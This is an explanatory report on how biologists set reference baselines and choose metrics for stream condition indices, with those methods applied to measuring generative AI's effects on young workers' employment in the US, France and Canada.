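Reference sites differ from one another even when people haven't damaged them, so biologists have to decide how low a score must be to count as damage. They commonly set the boundaries between condition classes at chosen percentiles of the reference scores. EPA's 2018–19 survey, the latest with published results, started from the 5th and 25th percentiles of each region's reference sites for its biological indices. A site below the 5th percentile is rated poor, one between the 5th and 25th is fair, and one above the 25th is good. For measures such as nutrients, where a high value is bad, EPA used the 75th and 95th percentiles instead.

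These cuts are conventions. A quarter of the reference sites fall below "good" by definition, and a cut at the 10th percentile would move many streams up to "good" without any change in the water. Wyoming also separated good from fair at the 25th percentile, but it divided the rest of its scale into equal parts instead of using a second percentile.

A score below the 5th percentile of reference sites means that fewer than 5% of reference sites score that low. EPA interprets it as a less than 5% probability that the site's condition is similar to reference. This doesn't follow, because that probability also depends on how common undisturbed sites are, which the percentile doesn't measure.

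The invertebrate index had a more practical problem. In some regions, reference sites scored lower where human disturbance was greater, so the percentiles were too low and the standard was too lenient. EPA corrected for this with data from 647 reference sites. It combined the chemical and habitat measurements into one disturbance score, fitted a line relating the index to that score, and used the line to estimate the index value for a site less disturbed than three-quarters of the region's reference sites. It then subtracted a margin for ordinary variation.

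In the Northern Plains, the fitted line was

predicted index = 79.66 − 14.95D

where D is the disturbance score. At the target value of D = 0.8723, the predicted index is 66.6. The typical scatter around the line was 14.55 points. Subtracting 0.675 times the scatter gives 56.8, the boundary between fair and good, and subtracting 1.65 times the scatter gives 42.6, the boundary between poor and fair. The multipliers correspond to the 25th and 5th percentiles of a normal distribution. The correction removes some of the leniency, but its target is still a site within the range of today's reference sites, not one without human influence.

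EPA's *National River and Streams Assessment 2018-19 Key Findings* gives as its headline finding that 28% of river and stream miles had healthy biological communities. Even if every stream were as good as the reference sites, the figure would be closer to 75% than 100%, because the cutoff for "healthy" excludes some of the reference sites themselves. "Healthy" also means similar to the better streams left in the region, which is a much lower standard in some regions than in others.

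### When no undisturbed sites remain

Good reference sites are scarce in many places. In 2020, Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality sorted 3,279 monitoring stations by human disturbance and put only 402 in the least disturbed class. Of the 647 sites that EPA used to adjust its invertebrate thresholds, 209 were in the Western Mountains and 32 were in the Coastal Plain, which covers much of the lowland South and East.

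If a whole region deteriorates, its least disturbed sites may deteriorate too. Suppose the best streams in a county have 20 species and a typical stream has 16, or 80% of the expected number. Thirty years later, the best streams have 15 and the typical stream has 12, which is still 80%. An assessment that renewed its reference data each time would show no change, although both had lost a quarter of their species.

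The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the human side of this problem in 1995, in a short essay titled *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Each generation of scientists, Pauly argued, takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts from a smaller stock. Over several careers a large loss can pass for a series of small ones. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as data, and mentioned a colleague's grandfather who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. (Measures of AI's effects could have the same problem if their starting year came after many people had already adopted it.)

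One partial remedy is to stop updating the standard. EPA revised its fish thresholds and most of its habitat thresholds after the 2013–14 survey because new reference sites had changed the results. In 2018–19 it left all the thresholds based on reference sites unchanged, to keep a consistent baseline for measuring trends. Fixed thresholds prevent further drift, but they don't account for what the region had lost before the first survey.

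Critics can fairly object that if no pristine river exists, nobody can measure how far a site is from that condition. This matters little when comparing neighbouring streams, because a site can be worse than others in its region whatever the region used to be like. It matters much more for claims about total human impact, and ecologists have answered the objection in several ways.

Historical records can describe communities that no longer exist. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Biological Condition Gradient* (Jackson, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2016) includes a case study in which a "synthetic" historical fish community was assembled for the Upper Mississippi, a river that dams and dredging have altered along much of its length. The guide's scale runs from natural to severely altered communities, so biologists can leave the top level empty instead of assigning it to the best surviving site.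 But the historical records are imperfect. Early collectors worked unevenly, often after farming and logging had begun, and a species may be missing from their notes only because nobody looked for it.

Models can estimate a condition that nobody has observed. Kilgour and Stanfield (2006), in *Hindcasting Reference Conditions in Streams*, studied Canadian tributaries of Lake Ontario, where there are few undeveloped areas and no agreed criteria for a least disturbed site. They modelled how stream condition varied with land cover across the full range of development, then used the model to estimate what each stream would be like with less development. They treated the difference between this estimate and the stream's present condition as the impact. They warn that the models cannot predict conditions outside the range of the data. If even the least developed catchment in the sample has some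 roads and farms, the estimate for a catchment with none is a guess. The method also assumes that a stream would have been like today's less developed streams, which may be wrong if people built first on the flattest and most fertile land.

Fixed thresholds state what condition is acceptable, so biologists don't have to find an untouched river. Maine's law, for example, classifies streams by the aquatic life they must support. Class C water must be able to support all native fish species, but the community may change as long as it keeps its structure and function. The state's biologists used their judgement to assign a set of streams to the classes, then built a statistical model that uses 31 measures of the invertebrate community to classify other streams in the same way. The thresholds stay the same when the region's best streams get worse. But the top classes require aquatic life "as naturally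 occurs", so for those the biologists still need to know what the natural community would be. If the legislature redefined the classes, they would have to reassign the streams and check the model's calibration again.

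## Setting a baseline for AI's effects on work

Labour economists who study AI have no good equivalent of the ecologists' least disturbed streams. In a survey for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, and no large economy has gone without it. To measure AI's effect on jobs, economists therefore have to construct a baseline by estimating what employment would have been without AI or with less of it.

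### Four ways to construct a baseline

The simplest baseline is the recent past. Many researchers set employment at 100 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and follow it from there. This comparison alone can't separate AI's effects from those of other important changes around the same time. US interest rates had begun to rise in March 2022, which tends to slow hiring. Companies that had hired heavily as the pandemic eased were cutting back. For Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, add a surge in immigration and, from early 2025, a trade dispute with the United States. They also note that older kinds of machine learning had probably begun to change jobs before ChatGPT.

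The starting date can determine the result. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, reported that the share of Canadians in their twenties working in high-paying occupations highly exposed to AI had slipped since 2022, following a sharp rise. A baseline set before the rise would show a smaller decline, or perhaps none.

Researchers can instead compare occupations that AI could affect more with occupations that it could affect less, over the same months. A recession that hits both groups equally doesn't change the difference between them. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, so anything else that affects office workers differently from builders and cooks would make it unreliable.

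Movement between the groups would also distort the comparison. Suppose that each group employs 100 young people and that AI leads employers in the exposed group to hire 10 fewer. If those 10 find work in the other group, the totals become 90 and 110. Exposed employment is then 18% below where it would be had it kept pace with the other group, although the total number of young people with jobs has not changed. Spillovers can also make the comparison understate the damage. If office workers who lose their jobs stop eating out, for example, restaurants may cut staff too.

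A third option is to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it late or not at all. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum did this in 2025 with data on 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised jobs for "AI integrators". According to a summary by AI World, junior hiring at those firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. ChatGPT had been released only months before, which seems early for many firms to have reorganised their work around it.

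Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the ones that do may already have been growing faster or planning to hire fewer juniors. Some may stop hiring in anticipation of AI, before they adopt it. Job advertisements also don't reveal adoption at firms whose staff started using a chatbot on their own. If adopters take customers from their rivals and the rivals cut jobs, adoption will appear to increase employment even when total employment falls.

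Finally, researchers can model an economy without AI, much as Kilgour and Stanfield modelled Canadian streams with less development. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that could be adapted for this. It represents 151 million US workers as software agents, each with skills, tasks and a location, and lets the user change assumptions about training, regulation and the speed of adoption. The paper leaves the simulation results for later work. Kilgour and Stanfield could fit their model to some lightly developed streams, but researchers modelling today's labour market have no current economy without AI to check their results against.

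### How researchers score exposure

Comparing occupations requires an exposure score for each one. Most scores start from O*NET, a US database of the tasks, skills and abilities that occupations involve. In a widely used version from 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task is rated 1 if the model could achieve this by itself, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average of its task ratings. If bookkeeping had ten tasks, with four rated 1, four rated 0.5 and two rated 0, it would score (4 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Stanford's researchers use a set of these ratings that GPT-4 produced.

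The Anthropic Economic Index uses conversations with the AI model Claude to estimate how much of its use relates to each task, and whether people are handing the task over or getting help with it. Mehdi and Frenette used a third approach. They rated occupations on how well AI can match the human abilities needed (exposure) and how far AI would complement the worker (complementarity), then split them at the median on both ratings. They classed software engineers and retail salespeople as having high exposure and low complementarity, doctors and teachers as having high exposure and high complementarity, and cashiers and chefs as having low exposure.

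A split at the median puts about half of all occupations in the high-exposure groups however capable AI becomes. Fixed scores, by contrast, go out of date as AI improves. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, gives an idea of how fast. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, according to *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit that helped to create the test. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

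If AI starts to affect occupations that older ratings classed as less exposed, the comparison group will suffer too and the measured gap between the groups will shrink. Rescoring the occupations every year would fix that, but results from different years would no longer be comparable. An index could keep the original groups for its main series and include a second series with updated scores.

### The 19% gap

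The most detailed comparison of this kind is Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. The researchers followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by the Eloundou score, divided them into fifths, and tracked the number of workers in each fifth relative to November 2022, separately for six age groups.

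Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

For every 100 young workers they had in November 2022, the exposed occupations would have 110 if they had kept pace. They have 89, or 19% fewer. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no comparable gap for experienced workers.

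The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Separations among these workers fell, so the figure does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group dropped by only 1.9% because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline. Part of the 19% may therefore reflect young people taking different jobs, as in the invented example of the two groups of 100. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so an index that used only the all-age total would hide the change among the young.

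The first version of the paper, in August 2025, gave a relative decline of 13%. That figure isn't comparable with the latest one, 19%, because it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the current, simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. The firm-adjusted estimates have also become more sensitive to such choices since the researchers improved their data processing.

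The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the results every month in its Canaries Dashboard, part of the AI Economic Indicators that it launched in June 2026. A second dashboard, the Takeoff Tracker, collects signs that AI is speeding up economic growth, such as changes in productivity and the capital stock. A third, the Adoption Monitor, tracks how many workers and firms use AI, so it measures the stressor. An index of effects should leave adoption out of the score, but researchers could use adoption data to check whether the effects are largest where people use AI most.

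### Other possible causes of the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated AI's causal effect. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms that had been in the data since 2018. The regressions adjust for characteristics of each occupation. These are the results for workers aged 22 to 25:

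| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of jobs advertised as remote or hybrid | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates peaked and came down.

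Adjusting for education changes the estimate much more. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3, so the data are consistent with either a large effect or none. Whether to adjust for education is disputed. If the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, an estimate without the adjustment wrongly counts that decline as an effect of AI. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. If that is what weakened the market, adjusting for education removes some of the effect that the researchers want to measure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, about 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range,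 and an index should publish both.

Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found a link.

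The pandemic complicates the choice of starting date. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Nearly half of the loss measured from mid-2020 therefore only reversed the earlier rise. Measured from either 2018–19 or November 2022, the loss is about 17 or 18 points, because relative employment had returned to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022. That agreement is reassuring, but the return to the old level doesn't prove that employment in the two groups would have grown equally afterwards.

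Two further results suggest that AI is a cause. When the researchers entered three measures of Claude use in one regression, only the measure of automation had a clear negative association with young workers' employment. Their employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, and the association weakened steadily with age. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

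The least settled question is whether the payroll sample represents the country. It contains mostly larger firms and follows only continuing ones, so it misses young people who join new firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 in the survey, where the confidence interval included zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but not on education, health and public administration, where the most exposed young workers did much better than the least exposed in the survey and slightly worse in the payroll data. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference. The 19% is therefore good evidence about young office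 workers in established firms, but too uncertain to use as a national figure.

### Results from France and Canada

In October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, a study of the French labour market by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily perform or assist with the tasks. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office occupations and links it to remote work, since jobs that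 people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate. The AI and remote-work explanations therefore overlap in France, as they do in the United States.

Hiring can fall without reducing the number of people in work. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and 30 join and 30 leave each year. If both numbers drop to 22, hiring falls by 27% but the firm still has 100 young employees. Something like this seems to have happened in France, where contract terminations also fell. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. That total covers all ages, so it could hide a decline among the young, as it does in the US payroll data. Even if employment holds steady, the people who would otherwise have been hired have a harder time finding a permanent job.

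Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada used the country's monthly Labour Force Survey. Between November 2022 and December 2025, the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5%, and the number aged 30 to 49 grew by about 10%. In both age groups, the differences between the study's three exposure groups were not statistically significant. The clearest sign of trouble was in jobs that involve a lot of coding, where the number of workers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 rose.

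| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Bergeaud and colleagues | Mehdi and Frenette |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Outcome | Number of full-time employees | New permanent contracts | Number of employees |
| Comparison | Two most exposed fifths against the other three | More exposed against less exposed occupations | Three groups by exposure and complementarity |
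| Result | 19% shortfall | Larger fall in exposed occupations | No significant difference |

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Hiring responds before headcount does, so the French result could appear in a country where total employment has hardly moved. The results also depend on the ages covered. In the unadjusted US regressions, the gap was 17.9 points for workers aged 22 to 25 but only a statistically insignificant 4.8 points for those aged 26 to 30. The Canadian group, aged 15 to 29, mixes new graduates with teenagers in their first jobs and workers with several years' experience. The Canadian result also comes from a sample survey, in which a modest difference between groups may not be statistically significant.

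Mehdi and Frenette's low-exposure comparison group in Canada had problems of its own. It included cashiers, and *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, found that vacancies for entry-level service workers such as cashiers and shelf stockers had fallen more sharply than vacancies elsewhere. If young people in that group were doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, AI could have harmed the exposed group without opening a gap between the two. AI may also have had little effect while a weak economy hurt both groups.

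A later Statistics Canada study leans towards the second reading. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* carries its conclusion in the headline, and Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Real differences between the countries may contribute as well. In the 2024–25 period, only 12% of Canadian businesses said they used AI to produce goods or deliver services. (The French figure of two-thirds leaves out small firms and covers any use, so the two aren't comparable.)

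The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) argues that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because AI is recent and its adoption by firms is still modest. That is a reasonable view of total employment, but there is stronger evidence that entry-level hiring has weakened in occupations exposed to AI.

For a composite index, the best candidate metric from these studies is the hiring rate of people in their early twenties in exposed occupations, relative to other occupations. The US and French results both suggest that firms adjust hiring first. The index would also need the share of the whole age group in work, to detect whether young people are finding other jobs. A headcount could be misleading because it can rise while that share falls. This probably happened in Canada between 2022 and 2025, when, by Mehdi and Frenette's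 figures, the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by 5% but the population of that age grew by 9%.

### What AI could do and what employers report

Two other American measures express AI's effect on work in dollars of wages. The Iceberg Index estimates the wage value of the skills AI could perform. Chopra and colleagues catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and matched them to the skills used in 923 occupations. They then scored each occupation from 0 to 100%, weighting its skills by importance, prevalence and whether a tool could perform them. In computing and technology, where adoption is already visible, the skills AI could perform are worth 2.2% of US wages, or about $211 billion. Including administrative, financial and professional work raises the figure to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

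Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses, and they compare it to a map of earthquake zones. A skill counts as exposed if AI has performed it in at least one setting, so the total can rise when a company releases a new tool, even if no employer buys it. Their main check on the method was whether people move between occupations with similar skills. The model identified 85% of those links, which supports its map of skills but does not show whether exposed workers lose their jobs. They also found that GDP, income and unemployment explain less than 5% of the variation in exposure. They cite this as a reason for a new index, but it also means that exposure is a poor indicator of a place's present unemployment.

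A state government could use the index to choose which occupations to survey, just as a river agency might sample first below the largest farms. The index should not go into a score for effects, because the score would then include possible losses as if they had occurred.

CAIS's wage loss dashboard estimates the wages lost per person in each state, using the job cuts that employers attribute to AI and the average salaries of the workers concerned. CAIS cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. If 100,000 workers each lost a salary of $90,000, the figure CAIS uses in its example of a software engineer, the total would be $9 billion a year. That is less than a hundredth of the Iceberg figure, though both are in dollars of wages. CAIS states that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and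 new jobs that AI creates. If everyone found an equally well-paid job after six months, the loss would halve to $4.5 billion.

The dashboard's baseline is the employer's own account of what would have happened without AI. One executive may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, because it makes the company look modern, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. In surveys of Canadian businesses, which rely on similar reports, about 6% of those using AI said it had led them to reduce employment.

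Even if every employer reported honestly, the reports would miss the main change in the US and French studies, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates has no job cuts to announce and so adds nothing to the dashboard's total. An index could use employers' reports as a separate metric for layoffs, preferably with a sample checked against the firms' sales and staffing records. It should not treat a low total as evidence that AI has had little effect on jobs.

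## Selecting metrics and rejecting weak ones

The hiring rate of young workers in occupations exposed to AI looks like a good metric, but an index needs several. Many promising measurements turn out to be noisy or to duplicate one another. Karr chose his twelve metrics from what he knew about fish in the Midwest. Biologists who work with less familiar animals or regions usually start with dozens of candidates and use field data to discard most of them. Their tests could also apply to AI metrics.

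### Five tests

In *A process for creating multimetric indices for large-scale aquatic surveys*, Stoddard, Herlihy and colleagues (2008) proposed testing each candidate metric in a standard sequence for range, repeatability, natural influences, response to human disturbance and overlap with other metrics. The best metric from each category then goes into the index. They standardized the sequence so that indices built separately for different regions could be combined in a national assessment. They tried it on invertebrates from 3,045 US stream sites, 1,390 of which belonged to a random national sample.

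EPA followed this sequence for the fish index in its national survey. It started with 162 candidates in eight categories, including species richness, feeding habits, tolerance of disturbance and non-native species. Its main rules were:

1. Discard a metric that hardly varies. A count of species must have a range of at least four across the sites, and a percentage must have a range of at least ten points.
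2. Discard a metric that isn't repeatable. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance among sites divided by the variance between repeat visits to the same site, must be at least 1.25.
3. Correct for stream size. If watershed area explains more than 10% of a metric's variation among reference sites, replace the metric with its deviation from the value expected for that area.
4. Discard a metric that doesn't respond to disturbance. A t-test comparing the least and most disturbed sites must give a value of at least 1.73 in either direction.
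5. Discard any combination of metrics in which two have a correlation above 0.7.

As an example of the second rule, suppose the number of species has a variance of 20 across a region's sites and 8 between visits to the same site in one summer. The ratio is 2.5. If the variance between visits were 18, the ratio would be 1.1, and a difference between two streams could easily be due to the days the crew visited them. EPA's limit of 1.25 is lenient. *Macroinvertebrate Bioassessment of Black Hills Streams, South Dakota* (Shearer 2006) required a ratio above 2.0 and kept six of 79 candidates. But EPA required the finished fish index to reach 2.5, and its invertebrate index, which has six metrics in each region, reached 2.8.

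Under the third rule, EPA's equation for the Coastal Plain predicts about 14 native species for a stream draining 10 square kilometres and about 20 for one draining 1,000. A catch of 17 native species is therefore about three more than expected in the small stream and three fewer than expected in the large one. EPA calculates the signal-to-noise ratio after correcting for stream size, because a metric that mainly reflected size would otherwise look very repeatable.

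EPA fits the equation to reference sites only. If it used all sites in a region where the large rivers were also the polluted ones, the correction would remove some of the effect of pollution. In *An algorithmic and information-theoretic approach to multimetric index construction*, Schoolmaster, Grace and colleagues (2013) instead estimate the effects of disturbance and of natural factors such as elevation together, then subtract only the natural part.

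Metrics can easily pass the fourth rule by chance. If none of the 162 candidates responded to disturbance, about 14 would still reach a t-value of 1.73 in any one region. EPA reduced this risk by favouring the metrics with the highest t-values. It then tried every combination of one remaining metric per category, which produced about 343,000 possible indices across the nine regions. About a quarter of them met the limits on correlation and repeatability. Among these, EPA picked the index in each region that best separated the least disturbed sites from the more disturbed ones, unless one of its metrics still varied with stream size.

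Picking the best of several thousand indices tends to exaggerate how well the chosen index performs. EPA set aside 118 sites to check the results, but all of them were least disturbed sites. EPA could therefore test whether scores for good streams stayed consistent in new data, but not whether the index would detect damage equally well.

### The European method

*Cook book for the development of a Multimetric Index for biological condition*, by Hering, Feld and colleagues, describes a similar procedure based on two European research projects and on work in Germany and Austria. Software can calculate more than 200 metrics from one list of invertebrates, so the first step is to discard metrics with a narrow range or many extreme values.

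The researchers then arrange the sites along a stressor gradient, a scale of increasing damage built from measurements such as oxygen demand, the share of cropland in the catchment or the straightening of the channel. They keep a metric if it correlates with the gradient. EPA's t-test compares only the two ends of the scale, while a gradient includes the sites in between and can show whether a metric changes steadily or only once the damage is severe. The European method is less strict about repeatability. Hering and colleagues advise against metrics with high natural variability but set no numerical limit.

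They treat two metrics as redundant if their rank correlation is above 0.8, and drop the one that has the higher average correlation with all the others. They also sort metrics into four types (composition, richness, sensitivity, and function, such as how the animals feed). The index must include at least one metric of each type that has a usable candidate, and ideally about three. Stoddard and colleagues take only one per category.

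Hering and colleagues also offer a version that screens metrics separately for each stressor, such as acidification or damage to the channel. The results then indicate what is probably wrong with a river as well as how bad it is. This version needs sites where the stressors vary independently, because if every acidified stream in the data also had a straightened channel, screening could not separate the two effects.

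### Survivors in the Ohio River and the Niger Delta

Emery, Simon and colleagues (2003), in *Development of a Multimetric Index for Assessing the Biological Condition*, built a fish index for the Ohio River from samples of 709 500-metre stretches. Of 55 candidate metrics, six failed the range test, 20 were redundant and 16 did not respond to disturbance, which left 13. Only two of Karr's original metrics, the numbers of sucker species and intolerant species, were kept unchanged. The number of darter species, which Karr had used for small streams, varied too little in this large river.

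Emery and colleagues used judgement as well as the tests to choose metrics. The number of species typical of very large rivers correlated only weakly with habitat and water quality, but they kept it because it reflects what the river used to contain and should rise if people restore the floodplain. They also kept the number of fish with deformities, damaged fins, sores or tumours. Such fish had become rare as the water improved, but an increase would be an early sign of new contamination.

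The other metrics needed a correlation of only 0.15 with some measure of habitat or water quality, which corresponds to about 2% of a metric's variation. The combined index still detected damage, with significantly lower scores in the first 500 metres below discharges of chemicals, heated water or treated sewage than at sites away from them.

In *Developing and applying a macroinvertebrate‐based multimetric index for urban rivers*, Edegbene, Arimoro and Odume (2019) had much less data, from 11 stations on eight rivers in Nigeria's Niger Delta. Only two of the stations counted as least impacted. Of the 77 candidate metrics, 26 distinguished those two stations from the rest, and 15 of these were also stable between the wet and dry seasons. Fourteen of the 15 were redundant with one another, with rank correlations of 0.78 or more. The researchers kept four of the 14 anyway because they represented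 different kinds of measure, along with the one metric that was not redundant, the abundance of very large invertebrates.

They tested the index on samples from two later years. It agreed with the chemical classification in 83.3% of cases at the least impacted stations, 75% at the moderately impacted ones and 22.2% at the heavily impacted ones. The first two figures are weak evidence that the index works, because "good" counted as correct for both the least and the moderately impacted stations. An index that rated every sample "good" would have scored 100%, 100% and 0%. This index rated the heavily impacted stations good or very good most of the time. Its scores did not differ significantly between the three classes of station, but did differ between the wet and dry seasons.

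Edegbene and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the index is effective and ready for routine use, which their results don't support. They suggest that animals recolonise the polluted stations quickly in the dry season, which may partly explain the results. But with so few stations and four overlapping metrics, the index's errors were unlikely to average out. Vadas and colleagues list metric screening among eleven concerns about how researchers build these indices.

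### When another metric helps

Schoolmaster and colleagues argue that researchers should judge how well a set of metrics tracks disturbance as a group, rather than judging each metric separately, because a metric with a strong response may add little to the ones already chosen.

Each metric's value consists of a response to disturbance plus an error, where "error" covers everything else that affects the metric, including weather, natural differences between sites and luck in sampling. When an index averages several metrics, their errors partly cancel. Suppose that n metrics have equal weight, equally strong responses and equally large errors, and that the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The signal-to-noise ratio of the index, compared with that of a single metric, is then

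gain = √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Signal-to-noise here means the response divided by the standard deviation of the error, so these figures are not comparable with EPA's ratios of variances.

| Number of metrics | Gain with independent errors | Gain with error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.37 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.41 |

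Averaging four metrics with independent errors doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four metrics raises the ratio by only 26%, and no number of metrics can raise it by more than about 41%.

Adding a metric can also make an index worse. Suppose an index has four metrics with equal responses and equal errors, and a fifth is added with the same amount of error but a weaker response. If all the errors are independent, the fifth metric improves the index only if its response is at least 47% as strong as the others'. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, its response must be at least 90% as strong. More generally, Schoolmaster and colleagues state that whether a metric helps depends on the strength of its response and on how much it explains that the other metrics do not. Later candidates tend to be weaker, so there is usually a best number of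 metrics, beyond which the index becomes less sensitive.

The usual tests for redundancy measure the correlation between the metrics themselves, not the correlation between their errors. Two metrics that both respond strongly to disturbance will correlate for that reason alone. If each has a correlation of 0.85 with disturbance and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. EPA's limit of 0.7 would exclude the pair, even though an index needs metrics that respond strongly and have independent errors.

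Hering and colleagues give figures for lowland rivers in Germany that show the problem in real data. The German Fauna Index, an invertebrate metric designed to detect damage to a river's physical habitat, has a correlation of −0.80 (just over the limit) with the share of animals that prefer the shallows near the bank. Of the two metrics, the Fauna Index has the higher average correlation with the others, ignoring signs, so the European rule would drop it. Yet it has the strongest correlation of the eight metrics in the table with the independent measure of habitat damage, at −0.75, against 0.55 for the metric the rule would keep. Schoolmaster and colleagues recommend removing only near-duplicates, with correlations above about 0.95, and deciding on the rest by testing the whole set.

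Redundancy can still be harmful. Van Sickle (2009), in *Correlated metrics generally yield a multimetric index with inferior performance*, built 1,000 indices from random selections of 55 invertebrate metrics and tested them on 152 reference sites and 47 impaired sites in the western United States. Among indices whose metrics responded equally well to disturbance, a rise of 0.10 in the average correlation between metrics reduced the share of impaired sites detected by 9.9 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in seven other data sets. This result is compatible with Schoolmaster's argument because, among metrics that respond equally strongly, any extra correlation must come mostly from shared errors.

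Testing every possible set of metrics takes a lot of computing. Twenty candidates allow about a million combinations, and each additional candidate doubles the number. Schoolmaster and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that builds an index by making the best available choice at each step, with a statistical criterion to decide whether another metric is worth adding. For wetlands in Acadia National Park in Maine, it selected four metrics, whose combined score had a correlation of −0.88 with human disturbance. They report that their indices predicted disturbance better than those built with other methods and used fewer metrics.

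They also acknowledge that an index chosen purely for its fit to one set of data is likely to apply less widely than one based on knowledge of how people damage an ecosystem. The algorithm can favour metrics that experts prefer, such as native species over all species, but this brings back some of the judgement it was meant to replace.

### Stressors that nobody has measured yet

Another drawback of selecting metrics for their response to disturbance is that the data include only kinds of damage that already exist and that someone has measured. EPA classifies sites as most disturbed if they have extreme values for measures such as phosphorus, chloride, fine sediment or bank disturbance. A metric that would respond to a new pesticide but to none of these would be rejected, and the finished index might then fail to detect the pesticide's effects.

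Index developers usually include metrics that cover different functions of the community. EPA's *Applying Benthic Macroinvertebrate Multimetric Indexes to Stream Condition* (2015) describes how they try to represent as many categories as possible, such as richness, tolerance, feeding and movement, because this makes an index more likely to detect multiple and complex stressors. For example, if a new pesticide killed the insects that graze on algae, a metric based on feeding could fall even if nobody had tested the water for that chemical.

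This answer is only partly convincing, because the metrics in every category normally have to respond to the old stressors first. Separate categories can also contain nearly the same information. In the Northern Appalachians, EPA's invertebrate index includes both the number of mayfly, stonefly and caddisfly taxa and the share of all taxa that belong to those groups.

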